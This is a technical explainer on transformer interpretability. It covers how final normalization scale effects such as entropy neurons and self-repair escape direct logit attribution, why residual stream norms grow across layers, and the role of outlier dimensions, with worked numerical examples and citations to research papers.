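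The rankings for Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B are also weak, since 7 to 9 of every 100 random groups did as well or better. Rankings depend on the replacement value too. Setting Llama-3-8B's entropy neurons to their median activations instead of their means lowered the rank from 99 to 84. Setting them three standard deviations above their means, or to their highest observed value if that was lower, changed the type of 99.5% of the model's answers.

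### Why did the answers change at all?

Tighidet and colleagues used greedy decoding, so an answer changes only if a different token gets the largest logit. Removing an ideal entropy neuron from a model without an output bias would not change any answer.

Let a be the token that the model originally chose and c the contextual token. Ablation adds a vector δ to the residual stream x and changes the scale from s to s′. The lead of c over a is then

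(w_c − w_a) · (x + δ) / s′ + (b_c − b_a)

where w_c and w_a are the two tokens' rows of W, and b_c and b_a are their entries in the bias b. The answer changes to c if this lead becomes positive.

Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B have no output bias, so their answers can change only through (w_c − w_a) · δ, the part of the write to the residual stream that the unembedding maps to logits.

GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Phi-1.5 have a bias after the final normalization, so a change in scale can also change the answer. Suppose (w_c − w_a) · x is 10, s is 10 and b_c − b_a is −1.1, so token a leads by 0.1. If ablation only lowers s to 9, (w_c − w_a) · x / s rises from 1 to 1.11 and c leads by 0.01. Because GPT-2 small's bias favours common words, a smaller scale would generally help a specific name against a common word. If many of the model's undefined answers are common words, this could explain part of the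 shift towards contextual answers.

By either route, a small change is most likely to alter the answer when the two leading tokens are nearly tied. If the model is less certain when it gives an undefined answer, that alone could make those answers switch more often. Repeating the ablation with the scale frozen would distinguish the two routes. Comparing the entropy neurons with random neurons that write vectors of similar length would show whether the direction of the entropy neurons' vectors matters.

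Greedy decoding also hides the most likely way for entropy neurons to reduce copying. If the contextual answer "Italy" has a probability of 95% and "France" has the other 5%, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.7 lowers "Italy" to 85%. A model that samples its answers would then copy less often, but greedy decoding gives "Italy" at either temperature. Measuring the probability of the contextual answer before and after ablation would detect this effect even when the answer stays the same.

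## Why does linear attribution miss these effects?

Interpretability researchers often judge a component by what it adds to the logits, usually measured with direct logit attribution. This method treats the final normalization scale as fixed, so an entropy neuron appears to do almost nothing. Stolfo and colleagues note that anyone relying on this assumption would have missed how entropy neurons work.

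### How direct logit attribution works

The final residual stream is the sum of the component outputs, x = c₁ + … + c_m, counting the token's embedding as one of them. (An analyst can split an MLP layer further into its neurons.) The analyst runs the model on a text, saves every c_i and the final scale s, and computes

a_i = W c_i / s

The entry of a_i for "Paris" is component i's credit for the logit of "Paris". The a_i of all the components add up to W x / s, the logits before any bias. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies why telling a model not to use a word can backfire, and uses this formula to compare the credit of attention and MLP layers for that word's logit.

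Linear attribution's credits add up only because it divides every component by the same normalization scale, s. But s depends on x, the sum of the components, so each component also affects s, and linear attribution ignores that effect.

Linear attribution also ignores what later layers do with a component's output. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists later attention heads, later MLP layers and the final normalization as sources of error. It calls normalization the mildest because all heads share the factor 1/s within one prediction, which leaves the ranking of their credits unchanged. But the ranking can differ when we measure each head's effect by removing it, because each removal produces a different scale.

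### Two meanings of "direct effect"

Researchers use "direct effect" for two different quantities. Stolfo and colleagues use it for the effect of an ablation on the loss when the LayerNorm scale is held fixed. Baroni and colleagues use it for the change in the logits when they subtract a component's output from the final residual stream and let LayerNorm compute a new scale.

For a last-layer neuron, what Baroni and colleagues call the direct effect corresponds to what Stolfo and colleagues call the total effect. An entropy neuron's direct effect is therefore large under Baroni's definition and small under Stolfo's. Calling Baroni's version the "full effect" and Stolfo's the "frozen-scale effect" avoids the confusion.

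The direct logit attribution of component i, a_i, is exactly how much the logits fall when we remove the component entirely and hold the normalization scale fixed.

### Two opposite failures

Suppose a model has RMSNorm and no output bias, and an ideal entropy neuron doubles the normalization scale, so that three tokens have logits of 3, 2 and 1. The neuron writes only into directions that the unembedding ignores, so direct logit attribution assigns it a contribution of zero to each logit. But removing the neuron halves the scale, which doubles the logits to 6, 4 and 2.

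Now suppose that a component's output is exactly half the stream, c = x/2. Its credits are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, half of each logit. Removing the component leaves x/2, which has the same direction as x but half the length. Normalization removes the difference in length, so the logits remain 3, 2 and 1 even though the component was credited with half of each.

One formula covers both cases. Let z be a token's logit before any bias, a the component's credit for it, and s′ the scale after removal. Removing the component leaves z − a at the old scale, and the new scale multiplies this by s/s′. The full effect is the old logit minus the new one:

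full effect = z − (s/s′)(z − a)

The credit exceeds the full effect by

a − full effect = (s/s′ − 1)(z − a)

The error therefore depends on the rest of the logit, z − a, which is usually much larger than one component's share. If z is 10, a is 0.5 and removing the component lowers the scale by only 2%, the full effect is about 0.31, more than a third less than the 0.5 that linear attribution assigns.

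Direct logit attribution and the full effect measure different things, and neither is simply the component's true contribution. Direct logit attribution divides up the logit that the model produced, and a component that supplied half of the stream did supply half of the unembedding's input. The full effect compares the model's output with what it would have been without the component. Full effects don't add up to the logit. If the stream consists of two equal halves, removing either one has no effect, but removing both removes the unembedding's entire input.

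### How large the gap is

Baroni and colleagues compared the two measures for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using the logit of the correct next token on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average absolute difference between credit and full effect was 49% of the average size of the full effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%). In a copy that they fine-tuned without removing LayerNorm, the difference was 58%.

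In the version without LayerNorm's division, the gap was 0%, as algebra guarantees, because s′ = s makes it zero for every component. This confirms that the division causes the gap, but the gap's size has to be measured in models that still divide. The later conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, reaches the same conclusion about direct logit attribution.

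The 49% gap is one average divided by another, so heads with large effects count most. The error in any one head's credit may be larger or smaller. Subtracting a head's whole output usually changes the scale more than replacing it with its average (mean ablation), so mean ablation would probably give a smaller gap.

The gap in a single token's logit also depends on the logits' zero point. In the example above, the gap was 2% of 9.5, or about 0.19. If something else in the stream raised every logit by 100, the gap would be about 2.2, though the probabilities would be the same. Analysts can avoid this by subtracting the average logit first or by measuring the difference between two tokens' logits.

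Even a small gap between a head's credit and its full effect can change how heads rank. The head with a credit of 0.5 in the example has a full effect of 0.31. If another head has a credit of 0.4 and leaves the scale unchanged, its full effect is also 0.4. Direct logit attribution ranks the first head higher, even though removing it has a smaller effect than removing the second.

### Self-repair through the scale

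Researchers often find that removing a component harms a prediction less than expected from its credit, an effect called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures self-repair for individual attention heads on ordinary text by comparing the actual change in the correct token's logit with the change expected from the head's credit. For example, if removing a head with a credit of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

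They had expected later attention heads and MLP layers to do nearly all of the repairing, but some of it came from the final normalization. When the removal of a head shortens the stream, the scale falls and the remaining logits grow. The change in the correct token's logit is then

(s/s′ − 1) z − (s/s′) a

which is the full effect with its sign reversed. With z = 10, a = 0.5 and s/s′ = 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31, so normalization alone has repaired 0.19.

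Removing a head's output reduces the norm of the residual stream unless that output points strongly against the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda suggest that outputs often align because, when one head strongly predicts the right token, other components probably do too.

They tested this on a last-layer head of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens for which the head had the most credit. When they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text (resample ablation), the scale fell on 90.66% of these tokens. It fell on 98.75% with mean ablation and on all of them with zero ablation, which deletes the output.

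In this model the last attention layer and the last MLP layer read the same input, so only the final normalization can respond to the loss of a last-layer head. Zero-ablating one such head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. The formula can produce this increase, since the logit in the example rises by 0.07 if s/s′ is 1.06.

Rescaling changes the size of a token's lead but not which token leads. Suppose the right token leads by 2, and a head supplies 1.5 of that lead. Removing the head leaves a lead of 0.5, and if the normalization scale then falls by a sixth, dividing by it raises the lead to 0.6. If the head had supplied 2.5 instead, removing it would put the wrong token ahead by 0.5, and the same drop in scale would increase that lead to 0.6. So normalization can make an error caused by ablation worse.

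Rushing and Nanda estimate the scale's share at around 30%, but they describe it in one place as 30% of a head's direct effect and in another as up to 30% of the self-repair. These can differ a lot. If a head has a direct effect of 1, and later components and the scale together repair 0.6, a repair of 0.3 through the scale is 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair.

The calculation also limits each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. For example, values of −50% and +60% average 5% without the limits and 30% with them. Rushing and Nanda say the figure shows that the effect exists but does not measure it precisely.

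Two papers from 2026 tested whether rescaling explains specific cases of self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the three main heads that copy the name reduces the lead of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate.

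Gong and colleagues looked for the backup heads by measuring how much each head's ablation effect grew after the main heads were removed. A backup head ranked above an ordinary head 94.1% of the time, and 98.3% of the time when they froze the normalization scale. So rescaling slightly obscured the signal that identified the backup heads rather than creating it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, report a much smaller share than 30%. They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. Other neurons opposed these in the normal model, and weakening the main neurons weakened the opposition in proportion. The opposing neurons were only responding as usual to a smaller input, although the effect looks like repair. Ahmad and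 colleagues attribute to normalization at most 4.5% of the change in the opposing neurons that they checked.

This is consistent with the 30% estimate, because the two studies measure different things. Ahmad and colleagues compare two runs of the disturbed model, one with an opposing neuron's normal activation and one with a replacement. Disturbing the main neurons changes the scale in both runs, so most of that change's effect on the existing logits cancels. That effect is the main source of repair in Rushing and Nanda's formula. Ahmad and colleagues also alter one or two neurons, and for their main results they keep the activations within the naturally occurring range, whereas Rushing and Nanda replace the output of a whole head.

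Rushing and Nanda think this kind of self-repair is probably a side effect of ablation changing the residual stream's length. They advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or to freeze LayerNorm while ablating. Freezing LayerNorm removes the side effect, but it also removes most of an entropy neuron's effect in GPT-2 small.

### Why gradients don't settle the matter

An analyst can also ask how the output would respond to a small change in a component. The gradient answers this, and it includes the change in scale. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the derivative of RMSNorm, leaving out the gain, as

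J = (1/s)(I − x xᵀ / |x|²)

where I is the identity matrix. The bracket removes the part of any change that lies along x, since that part only alters the stream's length.

In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how the output changes. This takes a separate run for each activation. Attribution patching saves time by estimating all these changes at once, multiplying the difference in each activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation.

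The linear estimate can be poor if the patch changes the stream's direction a lot. Suppose the stream is (1, 0), the patch replaces it with (0, 1), and normalization sets the length to 1. The first entry of the normalized stream falls from 1 to 0. The difference between the two streams is (−1, 1), but the derivative removes the part along (1, 0) and leaves (0, 1), so the estimated change in the first entry is 0.

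Baroni and colleagues expected attribution patching to improve without LayerNorm for this reason. They tested this on 480 "Mary and John" prompts, patching the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 small. The version without LayerNorm had a slightly larger error than the fine-tuned control. The average improvement across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so there was no clear difference.

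They conclude that other nonlinear steps probably cause most of the error. Direct logit attribution approximates only the final normalization, so removing the division makes it exact. Attribution patching also has to approximate the softmax in every later attention head and the nonlinear function in every later neuron. If a head gives 99% of its attention to one token, for example, the gradient of that attention weight is close to zero, even though a large patch could shift the attention to other tokens. Errors from different steps can cancel, so removing one may not reduce the total. The test covers one task in one small model, and normalization might matter more in other tasks or models.

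Researchers also disagree about whether gradients should include the effect of the normalization scale. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that including it makes components look less important than they are, because the gradient then also reflects how normalization compensates for changes to them. The paper instead treats the scale as a constant when computing gradients.

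By contrast, *READ* (2026), a method for explaining the outputs of video models, argues that an input that only lengthens the stream should get no credit, because the final normalization has no bias and the output therefore stays the same. The gradient removes the part of the readout direction that lies along the stream, which is 32% to 44% of the whole.

Holding the normalization scale constant and taking the full gradient suit different questions. A constant scale is suitable for finding which components produced a signal that the model uses, but it can't reveal an entropy neuron, whose signal is the change in scale. The full gradient detects the neuron, but it may assign zero credit to a component that supplies much of the answer if that component points in the same direction as everything else in the stream. In a model with RMSNorm and no output bias, the gradient credits of all components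 sum to zero because rescaling the whole stream doesn't change the output.

### Giving the scale its own share

The changes that *READ* measures are large. At the median, a block moves the stream by 23.8% of its length, and the first block moves it by 97%. *READ* therefore averages the gradient along the path from the stream before a block to the stream after it, instead of using the gradient at a single point. The resulting credit equals the actual change in the normalized logit.

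That credit depends on the order of the blocks. Suppose the stream starts as an unread vector of length 1, and two blocks each add the same readable vector, which also has length 1 and is perpendicular to the starting vector. The logit reaches 71% of its maximum after the first block and 89% after the second. *READ* would give the first block 71 percentage points and the second 18, while direct logit attribution would give each about 45.

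*MambaLIFT* (2026), a method for image models, assigns separate credit to the shared scale. A normalized value is the product of the stream's content and 1/s, so when both change, the analyst has to decide how to divide the change in the product between them. *MambaLIFT* averages the credits that result from changing the content first and from changing the scale first. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result, although the method as a whole is not a Shapley attribution of the network.

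The table shows these measures for a logit of 3 in the two failure cases. The last two rows compare the model with and without the component.

| Measure | Neuron that writes only to unread directions | Component equal to half the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 0 | +1.5 |
| Full effect | −3 | 0 |
| Gradient times the component's output | −2.25 | 0 |
| Averaged split: share of the content | 0 | +2.25 |
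| Averaged split: share of the scale | −3 | −2.25 |

The averaged split in the last column shows the two opposing changes, but the value of 2.25 is partly a convention, because the split depends on which change is made first. Changing the content first gives +3 for the content and −3 for the scale, while changing the scale first gives +1.5 for the content and −1.5 for the scale.

Mohammadpour and Franke avoid this choice by using ratios. They split the growth of a prediction's log-odds, the difference between two logits, into a content factor and a scale factor. For the component equal to half the stream, the content factor is 2 and the scale factor is 1/2, regardless of order. The logarithms of the factors add up, but the method works only if the log-odds keep the same sign. The content factor also splits into a sum over components, but the scale depends on all of them jointly.

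### Lenses, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Applying the logit lens to a single component, as Katz and Belinkov did, discards the length of the component's output. Dividing by the full stream's scale instead keeps the length, but this is direct logit attribution, which also misses entropy neurons.

An exact gradient also can't supply the direction for a removal test. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) tests whether a model uses a direction by removing the stream's component along it. The gradient through RMSNorm is always perpendicular to the stream, so this component is zero. The paper therefore uses the fixed direction from before normalization.

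Some newer models also normalize a layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) found that summing the raw outputs of the components in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct overstated what they added to the stream by a factor of about three. Including the extra normalization fixed this. The normalization applies one scale to all the heads in a layer before their output reaches the stream, so a head with a large output reduces what the others add.

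That paper recommends checking that the attributed parts sum to 90% to 110% of the true total. This check would detect the missing normalization in OLMo-3, but not the two failures above, because frozen-scale credits add up exactly in both cases.

Baroni and colleagues report that researchers usually treat the normalization scale as constant when they use sparse autoencoder features to explain a model. With the scale held constant, a feature that points into unread directions will have a list of favoured tokens that looks weak or meaningless, even if the feature controls the model's confidence.

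Attribution graphs, which map the whole computation, also treat normalization denominators as constants. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace a model's MLP layers with a network of more interpretable features. They then draw edges to show how much each feature directly contributes to other features and to the logits. For each prompt, they freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators so that the edges into a feature add up to its input.

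A feature that acts only through the final scale has no edge to the logits in such a graph. Ameisen and colleagues usually keep only the features with the most influence on the logits, so their pruning would remove this feature, and the finished graph would not show that it was active.

Ameisen and colleagues tested their attribution graphs by perturbing features in an 18-layer model and comparing its response with that of the replacement model. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew over later layers, and the replacement model's response became much less accurate in size than in direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing normalization denominators cause these errors.

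The missing normalization denominators plausibly explain the errors in size, because a wrong scale changes the size of everything a component reads without changing its direction. Attention was frozen in both models for this test, so attention patterns can't explain the difference. But something else must contribute, because the sizes were less accurate with larger sets of features, even though the denominators were missing for every set. Recomputing the denominators after each disturbance would show how much of the error they cause.

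Two papers from 2026 still do not trace effects through the normalization scale. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image-generating model, replaces LayerNorm with a version that subtracts the current mean but divides by a saved scale. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) passes credit through normalization unchanged. It assumes that normalization only changes the size of activations, but that change is the main effect of an entropy neuron.

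### Measuring both effects

An analyst can check for these errors by measuring an ablation's effect both with the normalization scale frozen and with it free to change. Mean or resample ablation is usually better than deleting the output, because deletion is more likely to change the scale by an unnatural amount. The table lists some patterns and what they suggest.

| Frozen-scale effect | Full effect | Likely explanation |
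|---|---|---|
| Large | About the same | The component changes the logits directly |
| Near zero | Large, mostly on entropy | The component acts through the scale |
| Large | Near zero | The rest of the stream supports the same prediction and grows to compensate |
| Lowers the correct logit | Raises the correct logit | Ablation has shortened the stream so much that rescaling overcompensates |

A difference between two logits can miss a change in entropy, so it helps to report both. Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 2 and 0. Halving the scale that normalization divides by doubles them to 4, 4 and 0. The difference between the two leading tokens stays at zero, but entropy falls from 0.89 to 0.74 nats. A change in entropy doesn't show that normalization caused it, though, because a token frequency neuron can also change entropy by acting on the logits directly.

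For effects through the final normalization alone, the second measurement needs no extra run of the model, because the analyst can compute the new scale s′ from the stream and the component's output, which are already available. Publishing s/s′ next to each component's credit would let readers calculate the full effect on any logit.

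## Why does the residual stream grow from layer to layer?

In pre-norm models, now the usual kind, only the input to each layer is normalized, and the residual stream's norm tends to grow from layer to layer. The normalization scale s therefore rises with depth, and each earlier write counts for less. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, suggest that models may use this growth to reduce the influence of old information. The growth could also be a by-product of adding up layer outputs without normalizing the sum.

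### How fast it grows

Heimersheim and Turner found that in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the stream's length grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, nearly fivefold in total. Most other models they measured also had long stretches of exponential growth. In GPT-2 small the stream grew faster than exponentially, while in some EleutherAI models it shrank at certain layers.

These averages leave out the first token, whose stream grows enormously in the first few layers and then changes differently from the other tokens' streams. The first token can't attend to any other token, so if every text starts with the same marker, its stream is always the same.

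Growth also varies among newer models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that over the layers it analysed, the stream's length grew by a factor of 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 4.3 in GPT-2 small, but only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. Gemma 2 normalizes each layer's output before adding it to the stream, which may explain the difference.

In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tracked a pre-norm model with 1.5 billion parameters during training. The variance of its residual stream grew roughly linearly with depth at initialization, but exponentially later in training.

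### Where the growth comes from

Independent writes of equal size would produce the linear pattern. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives this for writes of length 1. Independent random vectors are perpendicular on average, so their squared lengths add. After L layers, the stream has a squared length of about L and therefore a length of about √L. The next layer would have to write a vector of about that length to overwrite the stream.

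Exponential growth requires writes that get longer along with the stream. If a layer writes a vector c times as long as the stream, at an angle θ to it, the length grows by the factor

g = √(1 + 2c cos θ + c²)

To lengthen the residual stream by a factor of g = 1.045, a write perpendicular to the stream must be 30% as long as the stream, while a write in the same direction need only be 4.5% as long. Heimersheim and Turner found that uncorrelated writes of the observed lengths would produce far less growth than they measured, so the writes in GPT-2 XL must partly align with the stream.

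Each layer's input is normalized, so the length of the residual stream can't directly affect the layer's output. Later layers therefore produce larger outputs either because of their weights or because the content of the stream changes. Heimersheim and Turner found evidence for larger weights in the attention layers, where the matrices that turn inputs into outputs grow at about the same rate as the outputs.

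The MLP layers are harder to explain. When Heimersheim and Turner fed these layers random inputs of a fixed size, the outputs grew at the observed rate from layer 30 to layer 43, so the cause must lie in the weights. But no single weight matrix or bias grew at that rate. Instead, the share of neurons with a positive input to their nonlinear function rose between layers 5 and about 20. Random inputs are also an imperfect substitute for real ones, because they activated about four times as many neurons.

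Weight decay should discourage larger weights, but many training setups exempt the normalization gain γ from it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* suggests that γ produces most of the larger outputs. Heimersheim and Turner folded γ into the weights before measuring them, so their results are compatible with this explanation.

These findings suggest that the stream grows because a layer has to write a longer vector to turn a longer stream by the same angle. If training gives every layer a similar influence, each layer writes a vector whose length is a similar fraction of the stream's current length, and the stream grows exponentially even if the growth itself serves no purpose.

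### Forgetting by growth

Suppose an early layer writes a vector 30% as long as the stream, and the stream then grows by 4.5% per layer for 48 layers. The stream ends up 1.045⁴⁸ ≈ 8.3 times as long, so the vector is then 3.6% as long as the stream. The vector itself is unchanged, but a component that reads it after normalization with the same weights gets about an eighth of the original value.

This is equivalent to a stream of constant length that fades at every layer. Let x_l be the stream before layer l and δ_l the layer's write, and define y_l = x_l / gˡ. Then

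y_{l+1} = y_l / g + δ_l / gˡ⁺¹

RMSNorm gives the same output for x_l and y_l, apart from the effect of its tiny constant ε. With g = 1.045, each layer in effect shrinks the existing stream by 4.3% before adding its output.

Heimersheim and Turner argue that fading is easier than erasing. To erase a vector v, a layer must write −v, but it reads only v/s, so it has to estimate s. If its estimate is 10% too low, 10% of v remains. However, an estimate within about 12% of the true value is enough to match the eightfold reduction above, and that accuracy seems achievable if s is similar across tokens at a given layer. Erasure can also be selective, whereas growth fades all existing information, so a later layer has to rewrite anything that must last.

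There is some evidence that models do erase earlier content. Heimersheim and Turner suggest that the shrinking streams in EleutherAI's models could come from layers that predict the scale and cancel old content. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the angle between each layer's output and the stream in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. After the earliest layers, outputs in the first half mostly pointed against the stream, which suggests erasure, while those in the second half pointed along it. The measure is crude because it averages over many features and can miss new content written while old content is erased.

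In a clearer case of erasure, Cancedda found that the last layers of LLaMA2 remove a very long vector from the first token's residual stream. A layer could easily learn how much to subtract there because that token's stream hardly varies.

Joseph Miller tested forgetting more directly by letting each layer of GPT-2 XL read only the outputs of the previous k layers, in an experiment Turner describes in a note on his website. The loss fell from nearly 9 at the smallest k towards its normal value of 3.14 as k increased, with the steepest fall between 10 and 25. So GPT-2 XL seems to need information that is more than ten layers old. At 4.5% growth per layer, a layer's output still has 64% of its original size relative to the residual stream after 10 layers and 33% after 25, so growth alone would not have removed that information.

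Turner points out that a larger k in this test also leaves more of the early layers unaffected, because they had no older outputs to lose. Part of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing fewer layers.

### Do deep layers become too weak?

Later layers have little influence if their outputs don't grow along with the stream. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Removing a deep layer often hardly changed the score. They also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they applied normalization. In the pre-norm model, most layers after the first could be removed with little harm. In the post-norm model, which normalizes the stream after each addition, the deeper layers mattered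 more.

Sun and colleagues attribute this to the growth in variance. The larger s is, the less a given change in the stream affects what a layer adds to it. When s is very large, the layer acts almost like an identity function and passes such changes on nearly unmodified.

But growth by itself doesn't make a layer weak. If s and the layer's output both become eight times as large, the layer has as much effect as before. Steady exponential growth even requires substantial writes, since Heimersheim and Turner prove that at 4.5% growth per layer, the lengths of a layer's attention and MLP outputs must add up to at least 4.5% of the stream's length. The variance formula that Sun and colleagues derive gives exponential growth only as an upper bound. In the formula, each layer multiplies the variance σ² by about 1 + 1/σ, which adds about σ, so the variance grows quadratically.

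Csordás and colleagues found two signs that deep layers in Llama 3.1 70B have weak effects. Around the middle of the model, layer outputs became much smaller relative to the residual stream, and they grew again only in the last few layers. Outputs in the second half also pointed partly in the same direction as the stream, and that part of an output lengthens the stream without changing its direction.

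Deep layers also seem weaker on some measures than on others. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on what later layers computed, but that second-half layers were as important as earlier ones for the current prediction. They seem to refine the probabilities of the next token. A multiple-choice score can miss such refinements because it changes only when the top-ranked answer changes.

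Growth may not be the main cause of the weakness. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because many layers do similar work and average out one another's errors. Removing one such layer would then do little harm, whatever the norm of the residual stream. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that, among pre-norm models trained with 12 to 32 layers, the deeper ones had both higher final variance and less useful layers, but either growth or similarity between layers could account for that.

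### Designs that limit dilution

Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalized input of layer l by 1/√l. In a 130-million-parameter model, the scaling reduced the variance in the last layer from about 175 to about 25. It also lowered perplexity at every model size they tested, for example from 17.02 to 15.71 in a 1-billion-parameter model.

It is less clear that the improvement comes from stronger deep layers. Training could build the factor 1/√l into the gain γ, so the method changes how the model trains but not which functions it can compute. If writes were independent and proportional to the layer's input, the scaling would reduce layer 32's write from 18% of the stream's length to 9%. Sun and colleagues found that removing deep layers from the 130-million-parameter model caused more harm with scaling than without it. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome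 the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that scaling did not increase the use of later layers on any of three measures. Adding layers gradually during training did increase it, with or without the scaling.

Peri-LN, the design that Kim and colleagues study, normalizes each layer's output as well as its input:

x_{l+1} = x_l + Norm(f_l(Norm(x_l)))

Here f_l is an attention or MLP layer. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 use versions of this design. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* proves that with Peri-LN the size of the stream's entries grows at most linearly with depth and their variance at most quadratically. In pre-norm models, neither has a limit. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) uses a related design in a large language model, with output gains that start out smaller in deeper networks.

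Kim and colleagues trained each of their models from five random starting points. Peri-LN gave a lower loss and a higher average benchmark score at all three model sizes. The averages exclude runs that diverged, most of which were pre-norm, so the comparison probably understates Peri-LN's advantage.

During training, the gains on the output normalization came to vary with depth. When Kim and colleagues fixed the gains at 1, deeper layers changed the direction of the stream less, and the loss was slightly higher. This supports the idea that training adjusts the size of what each layer adds to the stream to preserve the layer's influence.

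Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replace the sum itself. Each layer reads a weighted average of the token's embedding and all earlier outputs, with weights from a softmax. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula, here with v₀ for the embedding, v_i for the output of layer i and q_l for a learned vector:

a_l = Σ_i α_{l,i} v_i, where α_{l,i} = exp(q_l · RMSNorm(v_i)) / Σ_j exp(q_l · RMSNorm(v_j))

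A layer can therefore give a high weight to a very early output, no matter how many layers come between them. RMSNorm prevents an output from getting a higher weight just because it is long. Because the weights sum to one, the weighted average is never longer than the longest output in it.

Storing every output takes a lot of memory, so a block version adds outputs as usual within each block of layers and applies the weights to the block totals. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 uses Attention Residuals, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another large model that uses the block version.

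The table shows one result for each method, with the last from the Kimi Team's published results. The rows aren't comparable with one another.

| Method | Parameters | Training tokens | Measure | Pre-norm | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm Scaling | 7 billion | 20 billion | Loss | 2.69 | 2.50 |
| Peri-LN | 3.2 billion | 30 billion | Loss | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| Attention Residuals | 48 billion (3 billion active per token) | 1.4 trillion | MMLU score | 73.5 | 74.6 |

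The models trained with the first two methods had little training text for their size, so these results don't show whether the advantage would last through a full training run.

### Is the growth a computation?

The residual stream's growth looks more like a by-product of pre-norm training than a mechanism for forgetting, but the three tests that distinguish a use of normalization from a side effect are inconclusive here.

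Freezing the scale is less useful for studying dilution than for studying entropy neurons. An entropy neuron needs s to vary between predictions, but dilution only needs s to be larger in later layers. Even the GPT-2 models with fixed divisors that Baroni and colleagues made could still dilute what earlier layers wrote, if the divisors were larger in later layers.

The directions in which layers write favour the view that the growth is a by-product. A layer that only needed to lengthen the stream could write in directions that later components barely read. But Csordás and colleagues found that the logit lens prediction gets steadily closer to the final prediction in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, so at least part of what these layers write is about the next token. Measuring how much of the growth lies in weakly read directions would be a stronger test.

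Models that remove or limit the growth with Peri-LN, LayerNorm Scaling or Attention Residuals do better than their pre-norm baselines, so strong growth isn't necessary for good predictions. But these models were trained without it from the start and may have learned other ways to discard information.

Limiting growth also seems to work less well in very deep models. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes widening the stream instead of limiting its growth, trained models with up to 512 layers. Peri-LN and LayerNorm Scaling, which both limit growth, got worse beyond 96 layers, while the ordinary pre-norm design kept improving up to 256. The two methods still broke down with depth even with each design at its own best learning rate, so unrestrained growth can't be the only obstacle to using more layers.

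## What do outlier dimensions do?

In many trained transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream are far larger than the rest on most tokens. Researchers call these outlier dimensions. In the last layer of several recent language models, they raise the logits of common words, much as an output bias would. There is much less evidence that models use them to control the normalization scale.

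### Most tokens or only a few

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) ran eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 50,000 passages each and ranked all the last-layer values by absolute size. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median value was in the top 1%, so it had to be extreme on at least half of the passages. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions, out of a total of 3,584 to 5,120.

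Massive activations, by contrast, occur on only a few tokens and can be 1,000 times the average value. Macocco and colleagues found none in the last layer.

Earlier papers often mix the two. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value reached 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and 6% of token positions. Spikes on punctuation alone could meet that condition. The one outlier they found in GPT-2 small appeared at only 6% of positions, while outliers in a 6.7-billion-parameter model appeared at about 75%. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, looked for "rogue dimensions" that dominate measures of similarity between tokens. Many of these responded strongly to the full stop or to the first position in the text.

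### How one coordinate shrinks the rest

Suppose a stream has 4,096 coordinates. One has the value h, and the others have a root mean square of 1. With RMSNorm and a gain of 1, the scale is

s = √((h² + 4095) / 4096)

| h | Scale s | Outlier after division | Typical size of the others after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 64 | 1.41 | 45 | 0.71 |
| 640 | 10.05 | 63.7 | 0.10 |

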